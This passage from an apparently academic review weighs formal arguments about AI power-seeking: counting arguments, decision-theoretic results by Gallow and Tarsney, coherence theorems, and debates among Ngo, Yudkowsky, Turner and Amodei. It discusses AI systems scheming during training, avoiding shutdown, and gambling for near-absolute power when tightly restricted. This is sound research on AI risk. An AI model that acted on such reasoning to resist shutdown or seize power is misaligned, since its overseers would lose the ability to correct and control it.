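He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, so half of the relabellings favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be four outcomes and 24 relabellings (assuming he gives each outcome a different value), and 18 of them would make some crime the best choice. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. His values came from his genes, his upbringing and his capacity to learn, and none of these worked by shuffling numbers among outcomes.

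Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that counting gives every relabelling equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if we have no other information. We do have other information, so how far that expectation applies depends on how much we have.

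In the example of the off switch and the two rooms, suppose that training has a 90% chance of giving the agent goals on which switching off is best, and otherwise leaves its goals random. The chance that it switches off is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/13, or about 91%. If training has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the figure is about 17%. The counting argument is the same in both cases. Almost all of the difference comes from a number that the theorems leave open. (Both percentages for training are illustrative.)

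Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to prefer switching itself off to disempowering humanity. He may be right, but his example of the old lady doesn't show it, because people have long experience of raising children who don't rob pedestrians and no comparable experience with superintelligent machines. His objection is a strong reason not to infer probabilities from the relabellings, but a much weaker reason to think that bad goals are unlikely.

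### Counting arguments about scheming

Joe Carlsmith (2023) and Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) are well-known participants in a parallel dispute about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A simple counting argument for expecting scheming is that an agent with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training, so that it reaches deployment with its goal intact, but developers intend only a few of those goals. On this argument, if all we know is that a system behaved well in training, it is more likely to be a schemer than to have the right goal.

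But similar reasoning gives a false prediction about neural networks in general. Suppose a network has learned to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs, and we show it 100 new ones. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with perfect performance on the old ones, and only one is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would do no better on them than someone tossing a coin. Networks routinely do much better, because training favours some labellings over others.

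A defender of the counting argument can reply that they never meant to give every possibility equal weight. They can argue that the probability of scheming depends on how strongly training favours each kind of system, and that training might favour schemers, for instance if a simple goal plus a plan to behave well is easier to learn than the complicated goal the developers intended. This reply is reasonable, and the success of networks on photographs doesn't refute it. But it relies on a claim about how training works rather than on counting, and that claim needs its own evidence. The number of possible schemers alone should therefore change our credence in scheming very little in either direction.

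### Gallow's three biases

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks which choices this makes more likely. He represents desires by giving each possible world a number, and assumes that the numbers for different worlds are independent, have the same average, and are distributed symmetrically around it. He says the agent is biased towards an act if its chance of choosing that act from n acts is greater than 1/n, which matches the weak sense of "convergent" described earlier.

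The worlds are very finely divided. A world includes which choice the agent made, so the agent can care about how it got somewhere as well as about where it ended up. With this assumption, Gallow proves that in any one-off decision the agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. If the only choice is between grabbing resources and leaving them alone, knowing that the agent is rational doesn't favour either. Biases appear only with three or more acts, or with a series of choices. He finds three:

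- A bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages over all of them, and so tends to be middling. An act with one certain result could be wonderful or terrible, and is therefore more likely to be the best of several. (Gallow proves this on the further assumption that the numbers follow a normal distribution.)
- A bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them and be certain to choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two worlds, and changing them gives it one. If all three worlds have independent and identically distributed values, it does better to keep its desires two times out of three.
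- A bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose there are thirteen prizes, and each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It should take the first prize only if that is the best of the thirteen, so it waits with probability 12/13.

The last bias involves the same arithmetic as the example of the off switch and the two rooms. Gallow warns against identifying it with self-preservation, though it looks like a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. He imagines an agent that can stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the agent's possible plans begin with a game of roulette, so an agent that is equally likely to settle on any plan will probably play. It is biased towards choices that might lead to more choices,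 even if they could kill it.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. If anything, an agent that enhances its own mind may leave more to chance, because it can't tell what it will decide afterwards.

These negative results assume that the numbers for different worlds are independent, which is at least as questionable as assuming equal weights for relabellings. With independent numbers, knowing that an agent loves a world with a million paperclips gives us no evidence about how it feels about an otherwise identical world in which it pressed a different button to make them. Almost every agent in Gallow's sample has scattered desires like these. An agent worth calling goal-directed would probably care about some features of the world and ignore most others, and resources might well help it change the features it cared about. So Gallow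 shows that ignorance about an agent's desires isn't enough to predict that it will seek resources, but he leaves open whether agents with more orderly desires would.

### Tarsney's ranking of positions

Tarsney tries to assume less about how likely different goals are. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random, subject to three conditions: swapping the outcomes' labels doesn't change the probabilities of the utilities, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He doesn't require the utilities to be independent.

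A ranking of positions in the tree is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain or almost certain to choose it. Each definition must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions.

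Tarsney's first four propositions are about four ways in which one position could give an agent more power than another:

1. If the better position offers every lottery that the worse one does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it, but isn't certain to. (This is strict convergence.)
2. If the better position extends the worse one's lotteries in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants it can get more of, the agent is almost certain to choose it. (Absolute convergence.)
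3. If the better position offers more lotteries only after we relabel some outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may not be more likely to. (Weak convergence.)
4. If the better position extends the worse one's lotteries in every direction, but only after a relabelling, the agent is more likely to choose it. (Strict convergence again.)

The proof of the first proposition is short. The agent can get anything in the better position that it could get in the worse one, so it never has a reason to prefer the worse. It sometimes has a reason to prefer the better. Because the agent can mix strategies at random, the lotteries available in the worse position form a solid shape with no dents. The better position offers an extra lottery outside this shape, so some set of utilities makes that lottery better than everything inside. Slightly different utilities would do the same, so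 an agent with random utilities has some chance of preferring the better position. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it is indifferent, it must therefore choose the better position more than half the time.

The third proposition is weaker because an extra option may appeal only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, one position gives the agent a single lottery weighted towards outcome 1, while the other offers a choice between two lotteries weighted towards outcome 2. Agents choose the position that favours the outcome they prefer, and equal numbers prefer each outcome, so the extra lottery attracts no additional agents.

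The fifth proposition limits all of this. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position, by power or by anything else, could predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses a single choice between two positions, with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, with a probability of 3/12 rather than 1/12.

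An easy-to-please agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless would rather rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1, against 11/12 in the other position. A hard-to-please agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless would rather triple the good one's chances, for an expected utility of 1/4 against 1/9. Tarsney's conditions allow a random agent to be almost certainly the first type, or almost certainly the second. So without knowing which type is more common, we can't tell which position agents would tend to choose, and the question of which position gives more power has no useful answer.

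Propositions 1 and 2 avoid this problem by covering only clear cases, which are rare because almost everything an agent does rules out some other option. Tarsney thinks survival comes close to being a clear case, if a living agent could always do nothing and get the same outcome as if it were dead. Free information is another, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources that help with every goal would fit Proposition 2, though he notes that this takes quite a bit of idealization.

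### When near-absolute power is within reach

The ranking is more useful at the top. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every possible set of utilities. No agent will have absolute power, but small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

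How much risk an agent would accept to gain absolute power depends on how much control it already has. As an illustration, suppose there are thirteen possible outcomes, and the agent's utility for each is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with absolute power could choose the best outcome, which is worth 13/14 on average, or about 0.93. An agent with no control, facing all thirteen outcomes with equal chances, can expect 0.5, so it would accept up to a 46% risk of an outcome worth 0 for the chance of absolute power. An agent that can already choose freely among ten of the thirteen can expect about 10/11, or 0.91, so it would accept a risk of only about 2%. A capable agent that people tightly restrict might therefore have more reason to gamble than one with many options, at least if its goals really are random.

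Tarsney contrasts a single agent that could take over with agents in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in the crowded world. How much weight his results deserve in a forecast therefore depends partly on whether one AI system will get far ahead of everyone else, a question about technology and politics rather than decision theory.

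### Resources in a divided universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. Their universe consists of separate regions, and resources from one region can be used for actions in another. They prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and can extract resources there that would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy interferes with that region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gains elsewhere are larger than anything at stake there. So if the region is the Earth, the far greater energy available in space doesn't protect it, because the agent can take both. The proof is correct, but it assumes much of what worries people, including that the agent can gain more resources than it uses in taking them, whatever the inhabitants do. Benson-Tilsen and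 Soares acknowledge that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

### Why agreement between models may count for little

Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney all find some tendency for agents with unknown goals to keep their options open. Scientists often take such agreement as a reason for confidence. Every model contains false simplifications, but if several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Philosophers call this robustness analysis and usually trace the idea to the biologist Richard Levins (1966). Michael Weisberg (2006) gives a later account. The reasoning works only to the extent that the models' assumptions really differ. Suppose four models each have a 30% chance of being misleading. The chance that all four mislead us is 0.3^4, or less than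 1%, if their faults are independent, but 30% if they share a single fault.

These models do differ in some ways. Turner and colleagues' agents collect rewards forever, Tarsney's care about a final outcome, and Gallow's can care about anything, including the route. That option-keeping appears in all three is a fairly good reason to think it doesn't depend on how one writes down a goal. But the three models, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's as well, have several assumptions in common:

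- The agent always takes the best available action for its goals, and has no trouble working out which one that is.
- It knows what its options are and how likely each result is.
- Its goals come from a random draw, a relabelling or a stipulation. Nothing in the model trains the agent.
- There is one agent that plans. Everyone else is part of the environment and doesn't bargain, retaliate or plan ahead.
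- The number of states, worlds or outcomes is finite.

The last of these is probably harmless. The others matter a great deal for trained systems, but agreement among these four models cannot support them.

Other formal work varies some of them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later theorem about "retargetable" decision-makers extends Turner and colleagues' result to more decision rules, and other results cover learned goals, given assumptions about which goals are compatible with training. The theorem about decision rules still counts relabelled objectives, so Thorstad's objection applies to it too. *The Veto Variable* concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". This fairly describes optimal policies and small simulated gridworlds. But researchers choose such settings partly because they are simple enough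 to analyse, and that simplicity could be why the results agree.

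## Asking whether theories of ideal agents fit trained systems

The formal models of power-seeking mostly describe ideal agents, but developers train a neural network by adjusting it a little at a time until its outputs score well, and the result may be nothing like a planner with a fixed goal. Applying the proofs to such a network requires a reason to think it will behave roughly like an ideal agent. The usual reason builds on Omohundro's point that inconsistent preferences can waste resources.

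### The coherence argument

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny to swap anything for something it prefers. A trader who knows this can swap the agent's apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple, charging a penny each time. The agent ends up with the same apple and three pence less, and the trader can begin again. A series of trades like this is called a money pump, and an agent that would accept one is exploitable.

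The coherence argument generalizes from such cases:

1. An agent is exploitable unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't be exploitable, because developers and competition will remove such weaknesses.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

The words "as if" mean that the system's choices match those of an agent with a utility function, whether or not the system contains one.

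People often treat the first step as a mathematical result. The theorem they usually have in mind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences match those of an expected-utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four axioms. (The options can be gambles as well as certain outcomes.)

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
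- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that might give it A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, points out that exploitation doesn't appear in this theorem. Deriving the axioms from exploitation requires a money pump for each axiom, and money pumps rely on assumptions about how an agent handles a series of choices. Thornley thinks the assumption behind the money pump for completeness is probably false.

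### Agents that can't compare everything

Thornley gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. But the dollar might make no difference, because the two are too different for the agent to rank. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

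An agent with such a gap seems exploitable. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It might trade both for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. It might then trade the album for the egg alone, and it would have lost a dollar for nothing.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album rather than take the egg alone. This rule protects it from every money pump for completeness. Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can think ahead.

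The best reply is that an agent with gaps can often do better by closing them. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using themselves as the example. They share a pizza, and each has his own utilities for the toppings:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

From time to time, someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom when the only route to pepperoni is through anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

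They can fix this with a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. For example, suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%, and that the contract changes this to 20%, 40% and 40%. John's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0, and David's from 2.1 to 2.2. A single agent with gaps in its preferences could gain in the same way by committing to more complete preferences.

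This gives some agents an incentive to become more like expected-utility maximizers. But the argument assumes that the pair ignore the future when they consider a swap, although they think about it when they sign the contract. It also assumes that they agree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell mention both problems and suggest ways round them. A more serious problem is that their agents refuse any swap they don't strictly prefer. An agent following Thornley's rule could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and so make the same improvement without closing any gaps. The reply therefore doesn't show that capable agents in general will end up with complete preferences.

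### Whether exploitability matters

Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who reviewed the arguments for catastrophic risk, published another critique of the coherence argument in 2025. He thinks there are money pumps for three of the axioms but that nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a disaster whether its probability is 10% or one in a trillion, which may be strange but doesn't guarantee a loss.

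Bales also doubts that capable systems would avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards seem to do well enough despite this. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Such a person could usually lie to the agent or threaten it instead. Full protection could also be very demanding, because finding the option with the highest expected utility takes an unmanageable amount of computation unless the agent describes the world quite crudely.

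Even if the coherence argument succeeded, its conclusion might predict nothing. If the agent with the fruit wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, its trades would maximize its utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a version of this objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which even a creature that just twitches is maximizing some utility function. If that function rewards exactly the twitches the creature was going to make, the creature has no use for money or power. So the coherence argument supports instrumental convergence only if we also assume that the system cares about outcomes that resources can help bring about.

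A weaker claim survives these objections. AI Impacts defends the view that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, and Bales accepts that systems may come to resemble expected-utility maximizers more closely than they otherwise would, especially in situations they often encounter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the best-known defenders of coherence arguments, also claimed less than many summaries suggest. He expected strong optimization to remove the inconsistencies that people could predict in advance, so others that nobody can spot may remain.

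Experiments suggest that more capable language models are more coherent, as this weaker claim predicts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the four axioms, but far better compliance among models that used more reasoning tokens (text a model writes to work through a problem before answering). Mazeika and colleagues, also cited in *Revealed Rationality*, found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms. But Chadwick and colleagues showed that the remaining inconsistencies in models' probabilities and preferences are enough to construct bets that guarantee a loss for the model. A model could also give perfectly consistent answers about gambles without pursuing anything for longer than it takes to answer, so these results are only weak evidence that a model will plan to get resources or avoid shutdown.

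### Momentum or fitness

The dispute about coherence is part of a broader one about what kind of thing intelligence is. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact and simple theory. Fitness is just as real and as important in its field, but no biologist can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is like momentum "realism about rationality". Someone with this view will find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, that very capable AI will probably be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, partly because the intelligence we know of, in brains and neural networks,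 is so messy.

Critics objected that the comparison doesn't identify the real disagreement. Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of rational agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but still wanted a theory of it. Biologists have learned a great deal from evolutionary theory without a formula for each animal's fitness. Another participant answered that inexact theories are much less useful than exact ones for building things, because errors accumulate when engineers stack one rough result on another. A third thought the theory of natural selection had done far more for medicine than this answer implied.

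Demski's objection seems right about instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about a tendency and doesn't need the precision of physics. Evolutionary theory gives us good reason to expect most animals to avoid being eaten, but it took more detailed knowledge to explain why some male spiders let their mates eat them. A theory of intelligence that resembled evolutionary theory might support fairly high confidence that many capable agents will seek resources, but much lower confidence about what a particular agent will do.

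By 2020, Ngo preferred to describe the dispute differently, as a disagreement about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the systems we are actually worried about. He doubted that the limit always makes sense. We can say that one animal is fitter than another, but it's hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be. Demski replied that much of his field's research started from ideal rationality in order to make it more realistic, for example by working out how a reasoner with limited computing power should handle mathematical uncertainty. Ngo was sceptical that this approach would get very far if the starting point was incoherent.

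For setting a credence, asking how far results about ideal agents extend to trained systems is more useful than asking what intelligence really is. The ideal limit can be informative about some things and useless for others. Someone who has no idea what perfect chess looks like can still predict that a grandmaster won't lose to a beginner in two moves.

Ngo is sceptical of present theories but allows that a precise one may be possible. He told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that general intelligence might be like energy at the start of the industrial revolution, an important idea that scientists only later made precise. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related split between researchers who think of intelligence as a single universal capacity and those who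 see many capacities suited to different environments. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Researchers in the first camp see the ant and a human navigator as solving the same problem in different ways, while those in the second see two different problems. Oldenburg and colleagues note that both camps can fit the steady improvement of larger AI models into their views, so it does little to settle which is right.

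### Deep theories and advance predictions

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that people might build an AI system that was far better than any human at proving theorems but had no goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that can drive red cars but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought the skills needed to prove hard theorems similarly overlap with those needed to manipulate people, and that anyone who doesn't know what the skills have in common will underestimate the overlap.

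Yudkowsky's confidence came from what he considered a deep theory. He thinks that solving hard problems involves searching for actions that lead to highly rated results, and that expected utility describes the structure of this search. Thornley quotes him as saying that for this class of problems we know of only one such structure with "a dozen mathematical spotlights pointing at it". If he is right, we can trust the theory in untested domains, much as a physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the fault in its design. Thornley's objections weaken this case, because several of the theorems Yudkowsky counts as spotlights either assume complete preferences or don't concern preferences.

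Ngo asked for predictions derived from the theory in advance. This is a reasonable demand, since a flexible theory can easily explain known facts. If someone can find a utility function to fit whatever a system does, the fit is little evidence for the theory, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Physicists trust conservation of energy because it has passed many tests that it could have failed.

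Yudkowsky could point to one partial success. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that one fairly general system could learn many skills, while Hanson expected systems to need separate training for many specific domains. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued for. But Ngo noted that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent, which was some evidence against a close connection between reasoning and pursuing goals in the world. Instrumental convergence depends much more on that connection than on Yudkowsky's view that skills generalize.

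Hanson advises testing abstractions on nearby cases, where we know a lot, before relying on them for distant ones, because new abstractions are easy to invent and most turn out not to be very useful. For instrumental convergence, the nearby cases are people, companies, animals and existing AI agents. The idea that agents gather resources to serve their goals fits people and companies fairly well. The idea that agents resist any change to their goals fits less well, since people often choose experiences, such as having children, that they know will change what they care about. Hanson's advice is best used as a reason to give more credence to the parts of the theory that have passed nearby tests. Ignoring every untested possibility would be too strict, because the systems that matter most will have no close precedent.

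### From optimal policies to learned goals

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the best-known theorems on power-seeking, now thinks that people should not have relied on them as a guide to trained systems. When Ngo first criticized his focus on optimal policies, Turner defended it as a simplification, like a physicist treating a cow as a sphere, which is useful if the physicist then asks which differences from a real cow matter. An agent also doesn't have to be perfect to notice that it will achieve less if someone shuts it down.

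Ngo answered that an optimal policy in any environment like the real world would be impossibly complicated and need unlimited computation. It would be more like a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation than like skill, so it isn't a simplified version of a skilled agent. He also pointed out that the theorems were about reward functions, while instrumental convergence is about the goals a system has learned by the end of training. Networks might, for instance, find it easy to learn to follow rules but hard to learn to plan towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward function would then produce agents without the convergent goals.

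Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that his own research was much less valuable because he hadn't listened. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about an agent that plans using its own goals. But they don't show whether training produces such an agent, which is what we wanted to know. He considers his later theorem about retargetable decision-makers more relevant to realistic systems because it doesn't require optimal behaviour.

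Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to account for training in the mathematics. They consider the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutting down. The training rewards don't determine how much it values many of the states it could reach by staying on, and Krakovna and Kramár prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that it will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups this result with those of Turner and colleagues. The result answers part of Ngo's objection, because it is about learned goals rather than rewards. But it assumes that the agent has learned a goal and acts on it competently, and, like the counting arguments about scheming, it depends on an assumption about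 which of the compatible goals are likely.

### Amodei and a critic

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar criticism in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He takes seriously the risk that AI will seek power, but he thinks that people who regard catastrophe as inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In more than a decade of working with AI systems, he has often seen neat theories about them prove wrong. He says one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that a model will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complicated, for example in taking on different personas.

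A critic on LessWrong replied that instrumental convergence already helps explain much in economics, biology and computer security, and that present AI systems don't show it clearly because they aren't yet powerful enough. The critic argued that a system that never developed such tendencies would be too weak for the things people most want from AI, and that even if someone built a safe and useful one, someone else could build a stronger one that did seek power.

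Another participant defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, but it doesn't act on this because its training has shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code exists. People often work like this too. Experts in established fields mostly see what to do and do it, and it is usually beginners who reason everything out from the goal. The same participant admitted that nobody could have put people on the Moon just by seeing what to do and doing it.

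The programming agent shows that a capable system could understand an instrumental reason and not act on it. It is much less clear whether this holds for projects as long and unfamiliar as a Moon landing, which are the cases the critic has in mind. But if "powerful enough" means powerful enough to show instrumental convergence, no observation could count against the critic's argument. Anyone making this argument needs to say in advance what a system would have to be able to do, without mentioning power-seeking, before the absence of power-seeking would be surprising.

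If Amodei is right that theories of ideal agents fit trained systems badly, that removes one argument for expecting power-seeking, but it doesn't show that power-seeking is unlikely. Many people who have seized power had inconsistent preferences and complicated personalities. A model could learn to gather resources as a habit, or by imitating someone ambitious, without being anything like an ideal agent.

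### Signs that the model fits

Some observations would tell us whether an ideal-agent model is a good guide to a particular system:

| Situation | The model fits if the system | The model fits badly if the system |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks its usual method | Finds another way to the same result, including ways that training never rewarded | Repeats the usual method or gives up |
| Someone describes the same choice in different words | Chooses the same thing | Changes its choice with the wording or with the persona it has adopted |
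| A cost now would bring a larger gain much later | Accepts the cost, even in an unfamiliar setting | Accepts it only in settings that resemble its training |
| It has more time to think | Makes choices that fit a single set of goals better | Solves harder problems but remains just as inconsistent |

No single row is decisive, because a well-trained habit can look like planning, and an ideal agent with something to hide might deliberately act inconsistently. A stronger test is to fit a simple utility function to some of a system's choices and use it to predict others that researchers haven't looked at yet. They can then compare its accuracy with that of a rival model, such as one that predicts the system will do whatever was most common in similar training examples. Suppose the utility function correctly predicts 85 out of 100 new choices. This is hardly any evidence that the system resembles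 an ideal agent if the rival predicts 84, but much better evidence if the rival predicts only 60. The utility function has to be simple and fixed before the new choices are examined, so that researchers can't explain each wrong prediction by adding a new desire.

The comparison should include choices about shutdown and resources, because an ideal-agent model can fit one part of a system's behaviour and not another. A programming agent might keep trying to pass its tests but show no preference about whether anyone runs it again.

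## Weighing the parts of the mechanism that are missing

Nobody can yet trace power-seeking from a network's training, through its internal computations, to its behavior. This gap could be a small problem or a serious one. Doctors used aspirin successfully before they knew how it worked, but they have also had persuasive accounts of how a treatment worked without knowing that it killed people.

### Mechanism sketches

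Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, call a description of a mechanism a sketch if it has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. A schema also leaves out details, but scientists know which parts and activities would fill it in. An example is "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein", which a biologist can use to predict the order of amino acids in a protein from the order of bases in the DNA.

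They also distinguish accounts of how something possibly works from accounts of how it plausibly or actually works. In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed a source of energy and a place in the cell, but no step that put the amino acids in order. James Watson included that step in his 1954 diagram. He adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and supposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid dropped into the one that fitted it. This was plausible and agreed with the evidence, but wrong. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most RNA was, hardly varied between species, so its holes could not have produced such different proteins.

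Zamecnik's diagram was missing a step, while Watson's included a wrong step that had to be replaced. An account with no gaps can therefore be further from the truth than one with an obvious gap. Anyone looking at Zamecnik's diagram could also see what to look for next.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can make a sketch of a mechanism look finished. They name a job that a part of the mechanism has to do without describing how the part does it. "Recognise", "goal" and "seek" can have the same effect in arguments about AI. "The system recognises that shutdown would stop it reaching its goal, so it resists" seems complete, but an engineer couldn't use it to find anything in a network. It explains only how resistance could possibly arise.

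### Whether causal claims need a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much a missing mechanism matters. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argued that causal claims in medicine normally need evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. A correlation can come from chance, a biased study, or a third factor that causes both, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out. Researchers also want causes to explain their effects, which Russo and Williamson think requires a mechanism. On their view, researchers need only establish that some suitable mechanism exists, which they can sometimes do without knowing its details.

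Smoking is the best-known counterexample. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, notes that the Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested restricting it in public places. At the time, the mechanism was plausible but not established. Another critic, Jeremy Howick, gives the example of soot, which doctors accepted as a cause of scrotal cancer before anyone had worked out how benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot, was involved.

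Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, contrasts a "mechanistic stance", which holds that a causal inference is justified only if someone has identified the mechanism, with a "black box stance", which holds that epidemiologists can and should infer causes without identifying one. Donald Gillies proposes a compromise in which the mechanism must be plausible but need not be established. Wilde finds the smoking example convincing but thinks the compromise has a drawback, because a merely plausible mechanism isn't enough if causal claims explain things by pointing to a mechanism that really exists.

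The early case for instrumental convergence in AI would have failed both standards. The two sides disagree about whether a correlation is enough by itself, but neither thinks that a story about a mechanism is. Even Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, who want medicine to take mechanisms more seriously, say that studies of mechanisms don't normally justify a treatment without other evidence. (The dispute is about when a claim is established, which is a high standard. A claim can fall far short of it and still deserve a credence of 0.3.)

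### Four historical cases

People who defend a theory with a missing mechanism often mention scientists who were right without one. People who distrust theory have their own examples, of good mechanisms that gave wrong answers. Here are two of each:

| Claim | Mechanism offered at the time | Evidence about the outcome itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands in chlorinated lime prevents childbed fever (Ignaz Semmelweis, 1847) | Particles from corpses on doctors' hands, which many doctors did not accept | Deaths of mothers in his clinic fell from 11.4% of births in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848 | Right |
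| Continents move (Alfred Wegener, 1912) | Forces from the Earth's rotation and from tides, which were far too weak | Matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic | Right |
| The Earth is 20 to 400 million years old (Lord Kelvin, 1862) | A hot, solid Earth slowly losing its heat | Rough estimates from rock layers, some of them much longer | Wrong: it is about 4.5 billion years old |
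| Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack save lives (common practice in the 1980s) | Patients with irregular beats die suddenly more often, and the drugs suppress those beats | No large trial had measured deaths | Wrong: the drugs killed people |

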